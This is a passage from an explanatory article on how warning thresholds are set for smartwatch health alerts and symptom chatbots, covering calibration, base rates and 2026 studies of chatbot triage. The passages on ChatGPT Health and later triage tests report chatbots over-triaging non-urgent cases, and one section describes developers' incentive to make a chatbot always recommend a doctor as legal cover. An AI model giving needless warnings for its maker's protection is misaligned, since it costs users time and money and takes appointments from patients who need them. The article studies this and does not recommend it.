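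The other arguments are weaker. The "better than zero" argument compares the watch with no warning at all, but the same watch could also have been set to be more sensitive. Later months will catch some of the missed cases, but perhaps not many. In the two-year study, most false alarms went to the same people, and the watch may also keep missing the same people, because someone whose pulse looks normal despite high blood pressure could easily have a similar pulse next month.

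The strongest objection to a high threshold is that checking an alert is easy. The watch's owner is advised to log cuff readings at home for seven days before seeing a clinician. If people follow that advice, the cuff will expose most false alarms before they reach a clinic, so the watch could send more alerts. Desai describes the watch and the cuff as a wide net followed by a more specific test, but Apple's watch misses 59% of cases. Designers usually make the first of two tests the sensitive one, because the second can remove false alarms but can't recover cases that the first one missed.

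Apple may reasonably doubt that people will follow the advice. Some will go straight to a doctor, and others will worry and do nothing. If many people do either, H is larger than the price of a cuff suggests, and Apple's threshold is easier to justify. The best threshold depends on what people do after an alert, which Apple can't see because its privacy rules prevent it from tracking results in the field.

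### A second measurement before the warning

The formula so far covers only two options, warning or staying silent. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added a third, testing first, which gives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should do nothing below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only in between, where the result could change the decision.

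Suppose a system should warn when a person's chance of illness is above 10%, and it can run a second check first. A positive result multiplies the odds of illness by 6, and a negative one multiplies them by 0.3. The check can change whether the system warns only if the person's chance starts between 1.8% and 27%. Below that range, even a positive result leaves the chance under 10%, and above it, even a negative result leaves the chance over 10%. Any cost or delay from the check makes the useful range narrower.

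A second check can remove many false alarms. In the second section's example of a detector with Apple's accuracy and a condition that 1% of people have, only 5% of warnings were true. If the system warned only when a second, independent test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% was also positive, about half of its warnings would be true, and it would find 37% of cases instead of 41%. Repeating the same measurement works less well. Even if its errors were independent, only 22% of warnings would be true, and the system would find 17% of cases. In practice, a watch that misreads a person's pulse once will often misread it again.

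Smartwatches wait for repeated signs of atrial fibrillation before warning the wearer. Apple's requires five irregular readings out of six. According to *Artificial intelligence-enabled atrial fibrillation detection using smartwatches*, Fitbit's algorithm requires at least 30 minutes of irregular rhythm. *Wearable smartwatches for atrial fibrillation detection and burden estimation after ablation* compared watches with continuous monitoring in patients who had had a procedure to treat the arrhythmia. Fitbit's algorithm detected the least atrial fibrillation, probably because it needs 11 irregular checks in a row and so misses episodes shorter than 25 minutes. Some of those episodes may be too short to need treatment. The study could not measure how many false alarms Fitbit's stricter rule prevented.

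A stricter rule can still lead to more warnings. Fitbit's study used a stricter rule than Apple's but notified about 1% of its participants, compared with 0.52% in Apple's. This may be because Fitbit's device monitored the pulse more continuously and its participants were somewhat older.

If the second measurement needs the user's help, some people will never take it. A request to record an electrocardiogram is also a kind of warning, since most people will guess the reason for it. Vickers and colleagues describe a way to account for such harms. They ask how many people it would be worth testing to find one case if the test were perfect. If the answer is 200, the harm per test is 1/200, or 0.005, which is subtracted from the net benefit.

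### Asking the user a question first

A question can also serve as a second test. Before sending an alert about a fast pulse, a watch could ask whether its owner has recently had a fever or drunk several cups of coffee. A chatbot can do the same before it says how urgent a symptom is. Questions take a few seconds, need no equipment, and can reveal facts that no sensor records.

But a badly chosen question can filter out the people who most need the warning. More than half of the people diagnosed with atrial fibrillation in EQUAL's watch group had no symptoms, so a system that alerted only users who reported palpitations would have missed them. Users may also misunderstand a question or play down their symptoms.

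Questions can delay help in an emergency. If someone types that half of their face has gone numb and they can't lift an arm, their risk is already above the upper threshold, and the chatbot should tell them to call an ambulance before asking anything else.

### Several levels of urgency

A system can also match its advice to the chance of illness, suggesting a home measurement at 3%, a doctor's appointment at 15% and urgent care only when a dangerous problem is likely enough. Each level needs its own threshold, which the maker should set by comparing that level with the one below it, not with giving no warning. In the invented table above, going to the emergency department for possible hypertension looked worthwhile above 50%. But if a home measurement finds the same cases, the trip adds harm and no benefit, however likely hypertension is.

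Having several levels of warning lets a system mention unlikely problems without frightening people. But it also produces more minor messages, which may teach people to ignore all the warnings. People may also take a low-level warning as permission to wait. Someone told on Monday to see a doctor this week could have a heart attack on Tuesday. If the system could only give urgent warnings, that person might have gone to the hospital on Monday. Each added level also gives the system another chance to misjudge how urgent someone's problem is.

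### Warning only groups with a higher base rate

A maker could also limit a warning to people like those in EQUAL, who were all 65 or over and at raised risk of stroke. TCTMD reports that the European guideline recommends screening everyone aged 75 and over, and people aged 65 and over who have a risk factor. The average participant in the Apple Heart Study was 41. If watches sent these alerts only to the people the guideline covers, a larger share of the alerts would be correct and doctors could do more in response.

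But younger people with the condition, including the few who need treatment, would get no warning. A high base rate also doesn't guarantee a high B, since the very old have more atrial fibrillation but may gain less from treatment.

A gentler version is to require stronger evidence before warning people at lower risk. Suppose a watch sends a hypertension alert when the chance of hypertension reaches 50%. Before the sensor data is considered, that chance is 14% for an adult under 30, so the data would have to multiply the odds by about 6. For someone aged 60 or over, the chance starts at 45%, and the data would only have to multiply the odds by about 1.2. The watch would warn more older people and fewer younger ones than it would with a single cut-off on the sensor score.

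The FDA has already cleared a plan that lets Apple add demographic data to the model and change the logic for sending notifications, provided the new version performs no worse than the original. The demographic data would come from what users enter at set-up, which may be wrong or out of date. Using age is fairly uncontroversial, but using race is a harder decision. Undiagnosed hypertension is more common among Black adults in the US, so including race could help the system find more of their cases, but it would also mean giving people different medical advice because of their race.

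### Letting users choose

Two people with the same chance of illness can reasonably want different things. Vickers and colleagues describe a patient with school-age children who wants to find any dangerous cancer early, and another who dislikes invasive procedures. A doctor can discuss this with each of them. A watch could instead offer a setting, perhaps one that lets users choose between more warnings, with more false alarms, and fewer warnings, with more missed cases.

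Users would have to understand the choice, and "Sensitivity: high" means little to most people, so the setting should give numbers. For example, the maker could describe one option as finding 40 of every 100 people with hypertension and wrongly warning 8 of every 100 without it, and give the corresponding figures for the other. The maker would need to measure the accuracy of each option, which makes two or three options more practical than a slider. Most people never change a default, so most owners would still get the option the maker chose.

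Anxious people may choose the most sensitive setting and then suffer most from its false alarms. The user's choice also affects other patients, because every unnecessary appointment is one that someone else can't have.

### Who decides what counts as harm?

The formula leaves open whose harms and benefits to count. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* accepts that the exchange rate is subjective and recommends plotting a range of reasonable ones. This is good advice for a researcher, but a product has to ship with a single threshold, and its users, its maker and the health service may each prefer a different one.

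People who don't pay for tests often want them even when the risk is very low. Jonathan Banks and colleagues (2014) gave 3,469 patients in English general practices descriptions of symptoms that carried a 1% to 10% chance of cancer. After reading the first description, 88% said they would want to be tested, and their answers varied little with the risk. The symptoms and tests were hypothetical, and patients may find real tests less appealing. Even so, many patients seem to want testing at risks below NICE's 3% threshold.

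In *How Good is the Apple Watch at Detecting Hypertension*, the Chicago primary care doctor Caspian Folmsbee imagines 10 million people using Apple's feature, 20% of whom have undiagnosed hypertension. The watch would correctly alert 820,000 of them and falsely alert 640,000 other people. Folmsbee argues that a more accurate watch would make little difference, because all 1.46 million would compete for appointments against patients who are already sick and waiting months. He probably overestimates how many would seek appointments. If people behaved like those in the Omron study, about 340,000 would see a doctor, and a week of cuff readings should reduce that further. But he is right about his main point, that part of H falls on people who don't own a watch.

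Health economists also include money in the formula. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* subtracts the cost of treatment from its benefit to a sick person and adds it to the harm of treating a healthy one. Both adjustments raise the threshold as the cost rises. This makes sense for a public health service with a fixed budget. It works badly if each user's own costs count, because an uninsured person, for whom an emergency visit could be ruinous, would get an emergency warning only at a higher risk than an insured neighbor. It would be better to lower the cost of acting on the warning, for instance by directing that person to a free clinic when the problem can wait.

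The maker experiences very little of either B or H, though it loses something if annoyed owners turn off notifications and gains from stories about watches that save lives. A maker that wants others to trust its threshold could publish how many false alarms it accepts for each case found, as NICE in effect did with its 3%. Doctors and patients could then argue about whether finding one case of hypertension is worth three false alarms or thirty.

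### Fear of being sued

Patients may sue a doctor who misses their heart attack, but few people sue over an unnecessary trip to the hospital. David Studdert and colleagues (2005) surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits, and 93% said they practiced defensive medicine, such as ordering tests that weren't medically necessary. The doctors were describing their own behavior, and malpractice insurance in Pennsylvania was unusually expensive at the time, so the usual figure may be lower.

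A chatbot developer has a similar incentive. If the chatbot always recommends seeing a doctor, the company can point to that advice when something goes wrong, whether or not the user read it. Even a warning that helps nobody protects the company, so its own threshold for warning can be close to zero.

Apple did the opposite, which suggests that companies don't always act on legal fear. Its feature has a published sensitivity and comes with a reminder that it misses some cases. That kind of reminder may protect a company when its product misses a case, much as advice to "see a doctor" may protect a company that doesn't want to make a judgment. A chatbot developer could also publish how often its advice misses serious problems, but would have to measure that first.

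### When nothing useful can be done

Public health officials faced these questions long before smartwatches. In 1968 the World Health Organization published ten criteria for screening programs by James Wilson, a British health official, and Gunnar Jungner, a Swedish clinical chemist. The disease should be important, and doctors should understand how it develops. Several criteria concern the test, which should be suitable and acceptable to the people who take it. Others concern what happens afterwards. There should be an accepted treatment, facilities to provide it and an agreed policy on whom to treat. The cost of finding cases should be reasonable relative to other medical spending.

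Hypertension meets these criteria well. It is common and dangerous, a cuff can confirm it, and cheap drugs reduce strokes and heart attacks. Atrial fibrillation meets them less well, because doctors have no agreed policy for brief episodes and trials of screening have not clearly reduced strokes.

Wilson and Jungner were writing about organized programs, in which somebody is responsible for follow-up. A smartwatch company can release a feature worldwide without knowing whether its users can get a test to confirm an alert. The same alert could have a high B in a city with free clinics and a B near zero where the nearest cardiologist is a day's travel away.

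If nothing useful can be done about a true finding, B is close to zero and the threshold rises towards 100%. Desai says her team rejects features that would cause anxiety without a clear next step. Parkinson's disease will test that principle. Ann-Kathrin Schalkamp and colleagues (2023) found that a week of movement data from a wrist sensor could help identify people who would develop the disease, up to seven years before their diagnosis. Doctors can treat the symptoms but have no established way to slow the disease, and most people flagged in a general population would never get it.

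Some people would still want to know, so that they could plan their work, move closer to their children or join a drug trial. For them B is not zero, but the maker can't identify them from their pulse or gait, so a feature like this should stay off until the user asks for it.

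## Can the system's own probability be trusted?

A rule such as "warn above 2%" works only if about 2 in 100 of the people the system rates at 2% are ill. If the true figure is 2 in 1,000, the system will send about 500 false alarms for each case it finds, instead of the 49 its maker accepted. Errors this large occur even in systems that are good at telling sick people from healthy ones.

### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

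Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026, *MedJev*) tested a small language model that answers questions with a probability instead of text. They gave it the records of patients who had spent a day in the hospital and asked whether each would die during the stay. In 92.6% of pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the model gave the higher risk to the patient who died. A conventional model trained on the hospital's own records did no better. But the language model's average predicted risk was 31.2%, and only 2.6% of the patients died.

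Measures of how well a system ranks patients can't detect this kind of error, because dividing every probability by twelve would leave the patients in the same order. For some products, the order is enough. A smartwatch maker, for example, can choose a cut-off by counting the false alarms each option causes, even if the scores aren't correct probabilities. But it needs correct probabilities to use the threshold formula, tell wearers how likely a problem is, or combine the result with other evidence.

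Calibrated probabilities are not enough either. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) points out that a model that gives everyone the base rate is perfectly calibrated, although it can't tell who is at higher risk.

They also show how a system can have good probabilities but fail to use them. In their invented example, an AI tool gives a patient with chest discomfort a 52% chance of reflux, an 18% chance of muscle pain and a 30% chance of one of three dangerous conditions. If the tool reports only the most likely diagnosis, the patient's risk of death or cardiac arrest within a month appears to be 0.1%, the risk for people who have reflux. Averaged over all five diagnoses, the risk is 5.6%. A chatbot that answers "this is probably reflux" could be right but leave out the 5.6% risk, which it should use to decide whether to warn the patient.

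### What an average hides

To check calibration, researchers group people by the probability the system gave them, then compare each group's average probability with the share who turned out to be ill. Plotting one against the other gives a calibration curve. If the system is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap between the two figures, weighted by group size.

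That average can look excellent while the warnings are nearly all wrong. Suppose a system checks 10,000 people for a rare condition:

| Stated chance | People | Cases expected | Cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 9 | 9 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 20 | 2 |

The gap is zero in the first group and 1.8 percentage points in the second, which holds a tenth of the people, so the calibration error is 0.18 points. That is far below the 28.6 points in Lee and colleagues' hospital test. But if the system warns at 2%, everyone it warns is in the second group, and it overstates their risk tenfold.

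The way researchers form the groups can hide even more. Many studies divide the scale from 0% to 100% into ten or fifteen equal parts, so people rated at 0.1% and at 5% fall into the same group, and errors in opposite directions cancel out. For a rare condition, nearly everyone is in that group. A maker should use much narrower groups at the low end and check the estimates most carefully for people just above its warning threshold.

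### Moving a model to a healthier population

Developers often build a model on a sample with many sick people, because a random sample would contain too few to learn from. The model's probabilities then reflect the sample's base rate. If 30% of the sample has the condition but perhaps 1% of watch wearers do, the model will give wearers probabilities that are far too high.

The standard correction uses the odds form of Bayes' rule. The prior odds are the base rate expressed as odds:

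corrected odds = model's odds × (new prior odds ÷ old prior odds)

If the model's output is 60%, its odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The old prior odds are 30 to 70, or 0.429, and the new ones are 1 to 99, or 0.0101. The corrected odds are 1.5 × (0.0101 ÷ 0.429), or 0.035, which is a probability of about 3.4%.

Dividing the odds for the model's 60% estimate (1.5) by the odds for its 30% base rate (0.429) removes that base rate and leaves a likelihood ratio of 3.5. The 60% looked alarming mainly because the model started from 30%.

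The correction can also raise a probability. Humpherys and Jones imagine a model that sorts breast images into "probably benign" and "suspicious". The model was built where 10% of images were suspicious, and it gives one image a 30% chance of being suspicious. At a clinic where 40% of images are suspicious, the corrected probability for the same image is 72%, so the most likely category changes from "probably benign" to "suspicious".

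### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that sick people in the new population produce similar sensor readings to sick people in the old one, and that healthy people do too. But hospital patients with a weak heart often have advanced disease, while a wearer who feels well may have a milder form that affects the readings less. If a reading is 3.5 times as common in sick people as in healthy people at the hospital, but only twice as common at home, the correct probability for the wearer is 2.0%, not 3.4%. A normal reading would also be less reassuring at home, because mild disease produces normal readings more often.

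Home recordings are also noisier. El-Medany and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI systems almost always ranked electrocardiograms with atrial fibrillation above those without it. Most of the recordings came from controlled or public collections, and the review warns that such results may overstate how well the systems work on recordings people make themselves.

The developer also needs the new base rate, and often has to guess it. If the developer assumes 1% but the true rate is 0.5%, the corrected probability will be 3.4% when it should be 1.7%.

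Another danger is mixing personal and average figures. *The information mismatch, and how to fix it* (2025) gives the example of a doctor who estimates a patient's chance of a blood clot from a score based on symptoms and history, then combines it with the published sensitivity and specificity of an ultrasound. Those two figures are averages over many kinds of patients, so they may not fit this one. Similarly, if a watch's model already uses the wearer's age, a watch maker who replaces the sample's overall base rate with the rate for that age group counts age twice.

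### 15,000 people for one point on the curve

The surest check is to find out how many people in the new population are ill, but for a rare condition this takes a huge study. Suppose a system gives a group of people a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disease, and its maker wants to confirm the true rate to within half of itself, with 95% confidence. For a true rate p, the number of people needed is roughly

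n = (1.96 ÷ 0.5)² × (1 − p) ÷ p

Confirming a rate of 1 in 1,000 to within about half its value takes about 15,000 people, of whom about 15 would be ill. The number of cases limits the precision, because when researchers expect 15 cases, chance alone can easily give them 8 or 22. They need about 15 cases however rare the disease is, so a disease ten times rarer takes ten times as many people. A 1% rate, for example, takes about 1,500 people to confirm equally well. Estimating a rate of 1 in 1,000 to within a tenth of its value takes about 384,000.

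All 15,000 people would have to come from the same group on the calibration curve, and somebody would have to find out whether each was ill, including those who got no warning. Smaller studies can be falsely reassuring. If a maker follows 1,000 people and finds no cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000.

This is why developers go back to samples with a high proportion of disease cases and correct the base rate afterwards. This is a reasonable compromise, but they can't fully test the correction without the large study they were trying to avoid.

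### How sure language models say they are

A chatbot will give a probability for almost anything if a user asks for one. Most studies of these numbers use exam questions and compare the model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, put 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions to six models, then asked each model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100. Four of the results, published in June 2026, were:

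| Model | Correct answers | Calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 6.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 9.4 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 12.7 |

The error varied by subject. It was 4.1 points for skin disease and 14.1 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. This is a concern for consumer warnings because preventive medicine is the specialty most concerned with checking healthy people. Some of the gap may be due to chance, because each subject had only 100 questions.

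*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) used 500 questions from the same collection. GPT-5 answered 83% correctly, with an average confidence of 81%. GPT-4o answered 78% correctly with 91% confidence, and Mistral-7B, a small open model, answered half correctly with 99% confidence. Telling GPT-4o that the information might be insufficient and that it should answer cautiously lowered its confidence by about one percentage point.

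The researchers then replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose it only 19% of the time and GPT-4o 38%. The test is slightly unfair because the question still contained all its original information. GPT-5's average confidence did fall to 69%, so its confidence partly reflected the problem.

Not all newer models do well, particularly with images. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, published in August 2026, Gemini read electrocardiograms for signs of a blocked heart artery. Its average confidence was 94% when it was right and 93% when it was wrong, so the number was almost useless for spotting errors. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark*, from the same month, tested two more recent models on mouth diseases and found a calibration error of 25 points for Claude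 Opus 4.7 and 8 for Gemini Pro 3. None of these studies covers the models released in autumn 2026.

### From exam questions to patients

A model's confidence in an exam answer is different from the probability that a person is ill. Good models get most exam questions right, so these tests provide little evidence about whether probabilities of 1% or less are accurate. Good calibration on exam questions may also not carry over to patient risk. Lee and colleagues' model had a calibration error of between 3 and 6 points on three sets of exam questions and case vignettes, but 28.6 points when it estimated patients' risk of death.

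*Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) tested two older open models by asking how likely each of 660 hospital patients was to have sepsis, an arrhythmia or heart failure. The stated probabilities ranked patients little better than chance. Llama 3's calibration error for heart failure, which 11% of the patients had, fell from 77 points to 1 when the researchers added the patient's sex to the description. A maker who tested only the prompt that included sex would have thought the model well calibrated, even though it still ranked patients poorly.

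### Do language models neglect base rates?

Base-rate neglect means judging a test result without considering how common the condition is. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) illustrates it with a mammogram that has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, used in a population where 1% of women have breast cancer. About 7% of the women who test positive have cancer, but people often estimate 80%, and so do some physicians.

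Language models learned from text that people wrote, and they can make the same mistake. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. It also reports that stating the problem in natural frequencies, such as "10 of every 1,000 women", reduces the error in both. More recent models do better on textbook problems but still do worse on base-rate problems than on most others. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (September 2026), the models answered nearly every question correctly, and their errors were concentrated in questions that needed Bayesian reasoning or concerned changing science.

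Unlike a textbook problem, a person at home doesn't give the model a base rate, so the model has to rely on an estimate from its training. *MoBayes* (2026) argues that models give too much probability to diseases that appear often in medical text. In its tests, GPT-5.4-nano working alone was much less accurate on rare diseases than on common ones. A system that used a language model only to collect symptoms, and a separate program to apply Bayes' rule, was about equally accurate on both.

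A chatbot might therefore overrate a rare disease when a user reports a positive test and underrate it when the user only describes symptoms. Making the model more cautious overall would reduce one error but worsen the other.

### The same question in different words

A person with a 3% chance of a disease should get the same estimate however they phrase the question. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) tested this on four diagnostic tasks with GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4. The researchers asked for each probability in the usual way, then asked again and told the model how they would score its answer. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the answers differed about as much as when the researchers repeated the original question. Llama's answers changed considerably more.

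The models did worse on a test of whether their probabilities were consistent with each other. For example, a patient's overall chance of diabetes should equal the average of the chances with and without regular exercise, weighted by how likely the patient is to exercise. The models usually broke this rule by more than a conventional statistical model did.

Yamin and colleagues also asked each model, in a separate conversation, to diagnose the patient or decline to. Knowing this decision as well as the stated probability helped predict who was ill, though only slightly for the strongest models, so the stated probability did not include everything the model had inferred. A maker that applies a threshold to a chatbot's stated probability may therefore warn different people than the chatbot would if asked to decide.

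Even when the probability is given, its wording can change the advice. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) presented identical odds as a chance of gain or a chance of loss. The category of the model's recommendation differed between the two wordings in 32% of cases, although it rarely switched between yes and no. In a conversational version of the test, first converting the odds to one standard form cut such changes from 34% to 7%, which is about how often the category changed when the same question was asked twice.

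### Ways to get better probabilities

One method is to ask the model the same yes-or-no question many times and use the share of yes answers as the probability. *TRIAGE* (2026) found that this beat a single stated probability only at around 30 answers, which takes about 30 times as much computation. The method is also too coarse for rare conditions. With 30 answers, the lowest result above zero is 3.3%, so one stray "yes" would trigger a warning at a 2% threshold. A model can also repeat the same mistake, so agreement among its answers doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025) found that models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were still overconfident on hard clinical problems when their confidence was measured this way.

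Developers can also read the probabilities a model internally assigns to each possible next word. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) found that these were better calibrated on exam questions than the confidence the models stated, though the difference was small for GPT-4o. The internal probabilities failed on Gao and colleagues' real patients, staying between 32% and 34% for everyone.

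Recalibration worked much better. Lee and colleagues fitted a formula with two adjustable numbers to patients whose outcomes they knew. One number multiplies all the odds by a constant, as the base-rate correction does, and the other spreads the probabilities out or pulls them together. With 50 patients, the calibration error for deaths fell from 28.6 points to about 3, and with more data it fell below 1. But 50 patients would typically include only one or two deaths, which is enough to bring the average predicted risk down from 31% but not to check whether patients rated at 1 in 1,000 really face that risk. The adjustment also has to be fitted to the right population. One fitted to exam questions made the model's calibration worse on a set of published case reports.

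For some conditions, the maker can use a validated risk calculator to estimate the probability. *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models* (2025) describes a chatbot that passes the person's details to QRISK3, a British formula for the chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years, and explains the result. This is probably the best option where a suitable calculator exists, but most symptoms have none, and users may not know inputs such as their cholesterol. A calculator built for patients in one country may also need recalibrating for use in another.

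Ordinary software should then compare the number with the threshold. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, published in May 2026, eleven models estimated each patient's heart risk as a percentage and also assigned the patient to a risk category. Claude Sonnet 4.5's category matched its own percentage in only 15 of 40 cases, and GPT-5's in 30 of 35. When the researchers used a fixed rule to derive the category from the percentage, GPT-5's agreement with the reference categories rose from 0.57 to 0.87, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

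The chatbot can still distort a correct number when explaining it. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) found that language models describe probabilities in fairly consistent words that don't match the numbers well, and that supplying a better statistical estimate doesn't solve this. A maker can at least have the software insert the calculated figure into the message, so the user sees it whatever words the model uses.

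## How well do chatbots judge urgency?

A chatbot usually tells someone with symptoms how soon to get care, a judgment doctors call triage, and rarely gives the probability of an illness. Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the case needs, and over-triage means advising more. Telling someone with a severe asthma attack to see a doctor tomorrow is under-triage, even though it recommends a doctor, because the person needs emergency care now.

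Several research groups tested this in 2026, mostly with invented patients. The chatbots' error rates for emergencies ranged from about 5% to more than 50%. Much of that spread comes from which cases the researchers chose and how they asked for and scored the answers.

### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began the experiment they describe in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote two versions of each of 30 cases from 21 fields of medicine. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results. They sent ChatGPT Health 16 variants of each of the 60 versions, changing the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether the message included someone's misleading opinion,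 such as "My friend said it's nothing serious".

ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four answers to each of the 960 messages. Three doctors had already agreed on the right ones. For half of the vignettes they accepted either of two neighboring answers. The other half had a single correct answer:

| Correct advice | Vignettes | Responses | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
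| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

The chatbot under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%), each time advising a visit within 24 to 48 hours. It over-triaged non-urgent cases in 83 of 128 responses (64.8%), usually by recommending an appointment, but never sent any of those patients to the emergency department.

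Over-triage depended heavily on test results. When a 24-year-old with a sore throat had a negative strep test, the chatbot correctly told him to stay home every time. Without the test result, it told him to see a doctor in 13 of 16 responses. Across all the non-urgent cases, the chatbot over-triaged 95% of messages that gave only symptoms and 34% of messages that also included findings. Few people with a sore throat have a strep result, so the higher figure is closer to what users would experience.

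Of the 33 missed emergencies, 28 involved an asthma attack and five involved diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. In one asthma response, the chatbot noted that the patient's raised carbon dioxide was an early sign of poor breathing, then discounted it. In a separate test of strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, none of its 128 responses underestimated the urgency. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, told Riddle that the chatbot struggled when there was an "element of time", meaning that it misjudged how long a patient could safely wait.

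Opinions from friends and family affected the advice only in the borderline cases, where the share of responses with changed advice rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. About half of the changes were toward less urgent care. Race and sex had no significant effect, but the test was too small to rule out a meaningful effect.

OpenAI objected to the method, with spokesperson Brianna Bower telling Healthcare Brew (2026) that "this study design does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company said it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and was still improving it before a wider release. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real users leave things out, so a chatbot that fails with tidy, complete descriptions is unlikely to do better with theirs. This doesn't answer the objection, because they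 instructed the chatbot to choose an answer even when it would normally ask a question, so it couldn't ask for missing details.

### Four vignettes and a forced letter

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the result came from the test itself. It notes that the 51.6% rests on just four vignettes: the asthma attack and the ketoacidosis, in two versions each. Sending the same asthma attack 16 times with small changes shows little about how a chatbot would handle other emergencies.

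They put one variant of each of the 60 vignettes to six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in four formats. On the four emergency vignettes, the results were:

| Patient's message | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | One of four letters, with the original instructions | 17% |
| Original wording | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
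| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |

Two AI judges converted the free-text answers into letters. When the rewritten message described ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The judges scored only the main recommendation, so they often recorded this advice as a visit within 24 to 48 hours, which counts as a missed emergency. When the models were asked to answer with a letter, they chose the emergency department all 12 times.

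One doctor reviewed a sample of the free-text answers and considered most of them safe, including the two from these emergency vignettes. But this is only one doctor's judgment of a small sample.

In an earlier experiment, using an asthma case they wrote themselves, the same researchers found the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but in none of the 25 where it had to pick a letter. Two Claude models got the case right every time in both formats. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers concluded that natural conversation restores the models' performance. They have since withdrawn that as a general claim, and now argue that the format can raise or lower the measured error rate. They also acknowledge that the models generated a new answer for each format, so they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how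 the judges scored it.

### What survives of the original finding

The 51.6% figure is not a usable estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, because it covers only two illnesses and doctors disagree about one of them. The reviewing doctor did not accept that the asthma patient necessarily needed an emergency department, since the patient could still speak in full sentences.

But Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable where they work. They note that on the variants they used, it had under-triaged only one of the four emergency vignettes. That result makes it look better than it was, because in the asthma case without test results, ChatGPT Health answered only one of the 16 variants correctly, and that happened to be the one in the comparison.

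The forced letter can't fully explain ChatGPT Health's errors in the asthma case with test results. The patient has used his rescue inhaler four times without relief, and his carbon dioxide is raised. ChatGPT Health under-triaged him in 13 of 16 responses, but the six other models, given the same instructions, sent him to the emergency department all 12 times. ChatGPT Health ran on GPT-5 mini, a smaller model than most of the others, which may explain some of the gap.

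The over-triage finding also holds, though it is based on only eight vignettes. The replication did not examine those cases separately, but the six models' free-text answers also overstated urgency somewhat more often than they understated it.

Other products have done better on emergencies. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence, a chatbot built for clinicians, underestimated the urgency of 12.5% of the emergencies in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study. All of its errors were in cases without test results.

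*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested newer models on questions about breathing problems. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. All three over-triaged in 5% to 7% of all their responses, much less often than ChatGPT Health had. This suggests progress, though the questions were different. None of these tests includes a model released since August 2026.

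Tests based on real patients are rarer. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy* used information from 37 people in an emergency department and compared each system's advice with doctors' judgments. ChatGPT 3.5 gave unsafe advice in 15 cases, ChatGPT 4.0 in 8, and Ada, a conventional symptom checker, in 5. Those versions of ChatGPT are long out of date. Tests on patient cases also don't show how well a chatbot would work for members of the public, who trials have found may describe their symptoms badly or ignore the advice.

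### Asking before advising

*CARE-BENCH*, a collection of test cases that Hua and colleagues released in August 2026, measures whether chatbots respond to a complaint like "I feel dizzy" as a nurse would, by asking a question before recommending anything. The researchers took cases from existing collections of medical conversations and patient questions, then had GPT-5.5 rewrite them so that the patient reveals information in up to three rounds. After each round, the right response is one of four: ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend non-urgent care, or recommend urgent care, which means the same day or sooner.

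The researchers tested 11 models on 269 rounds from 123 cases. They ran the test in two versions, one with only the patient's words and one that added a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. GPT-5.5 then sorted the replies into the four categories. Two human reviewers checked a sample and agreed with its sorting 95% and 85% of the time.

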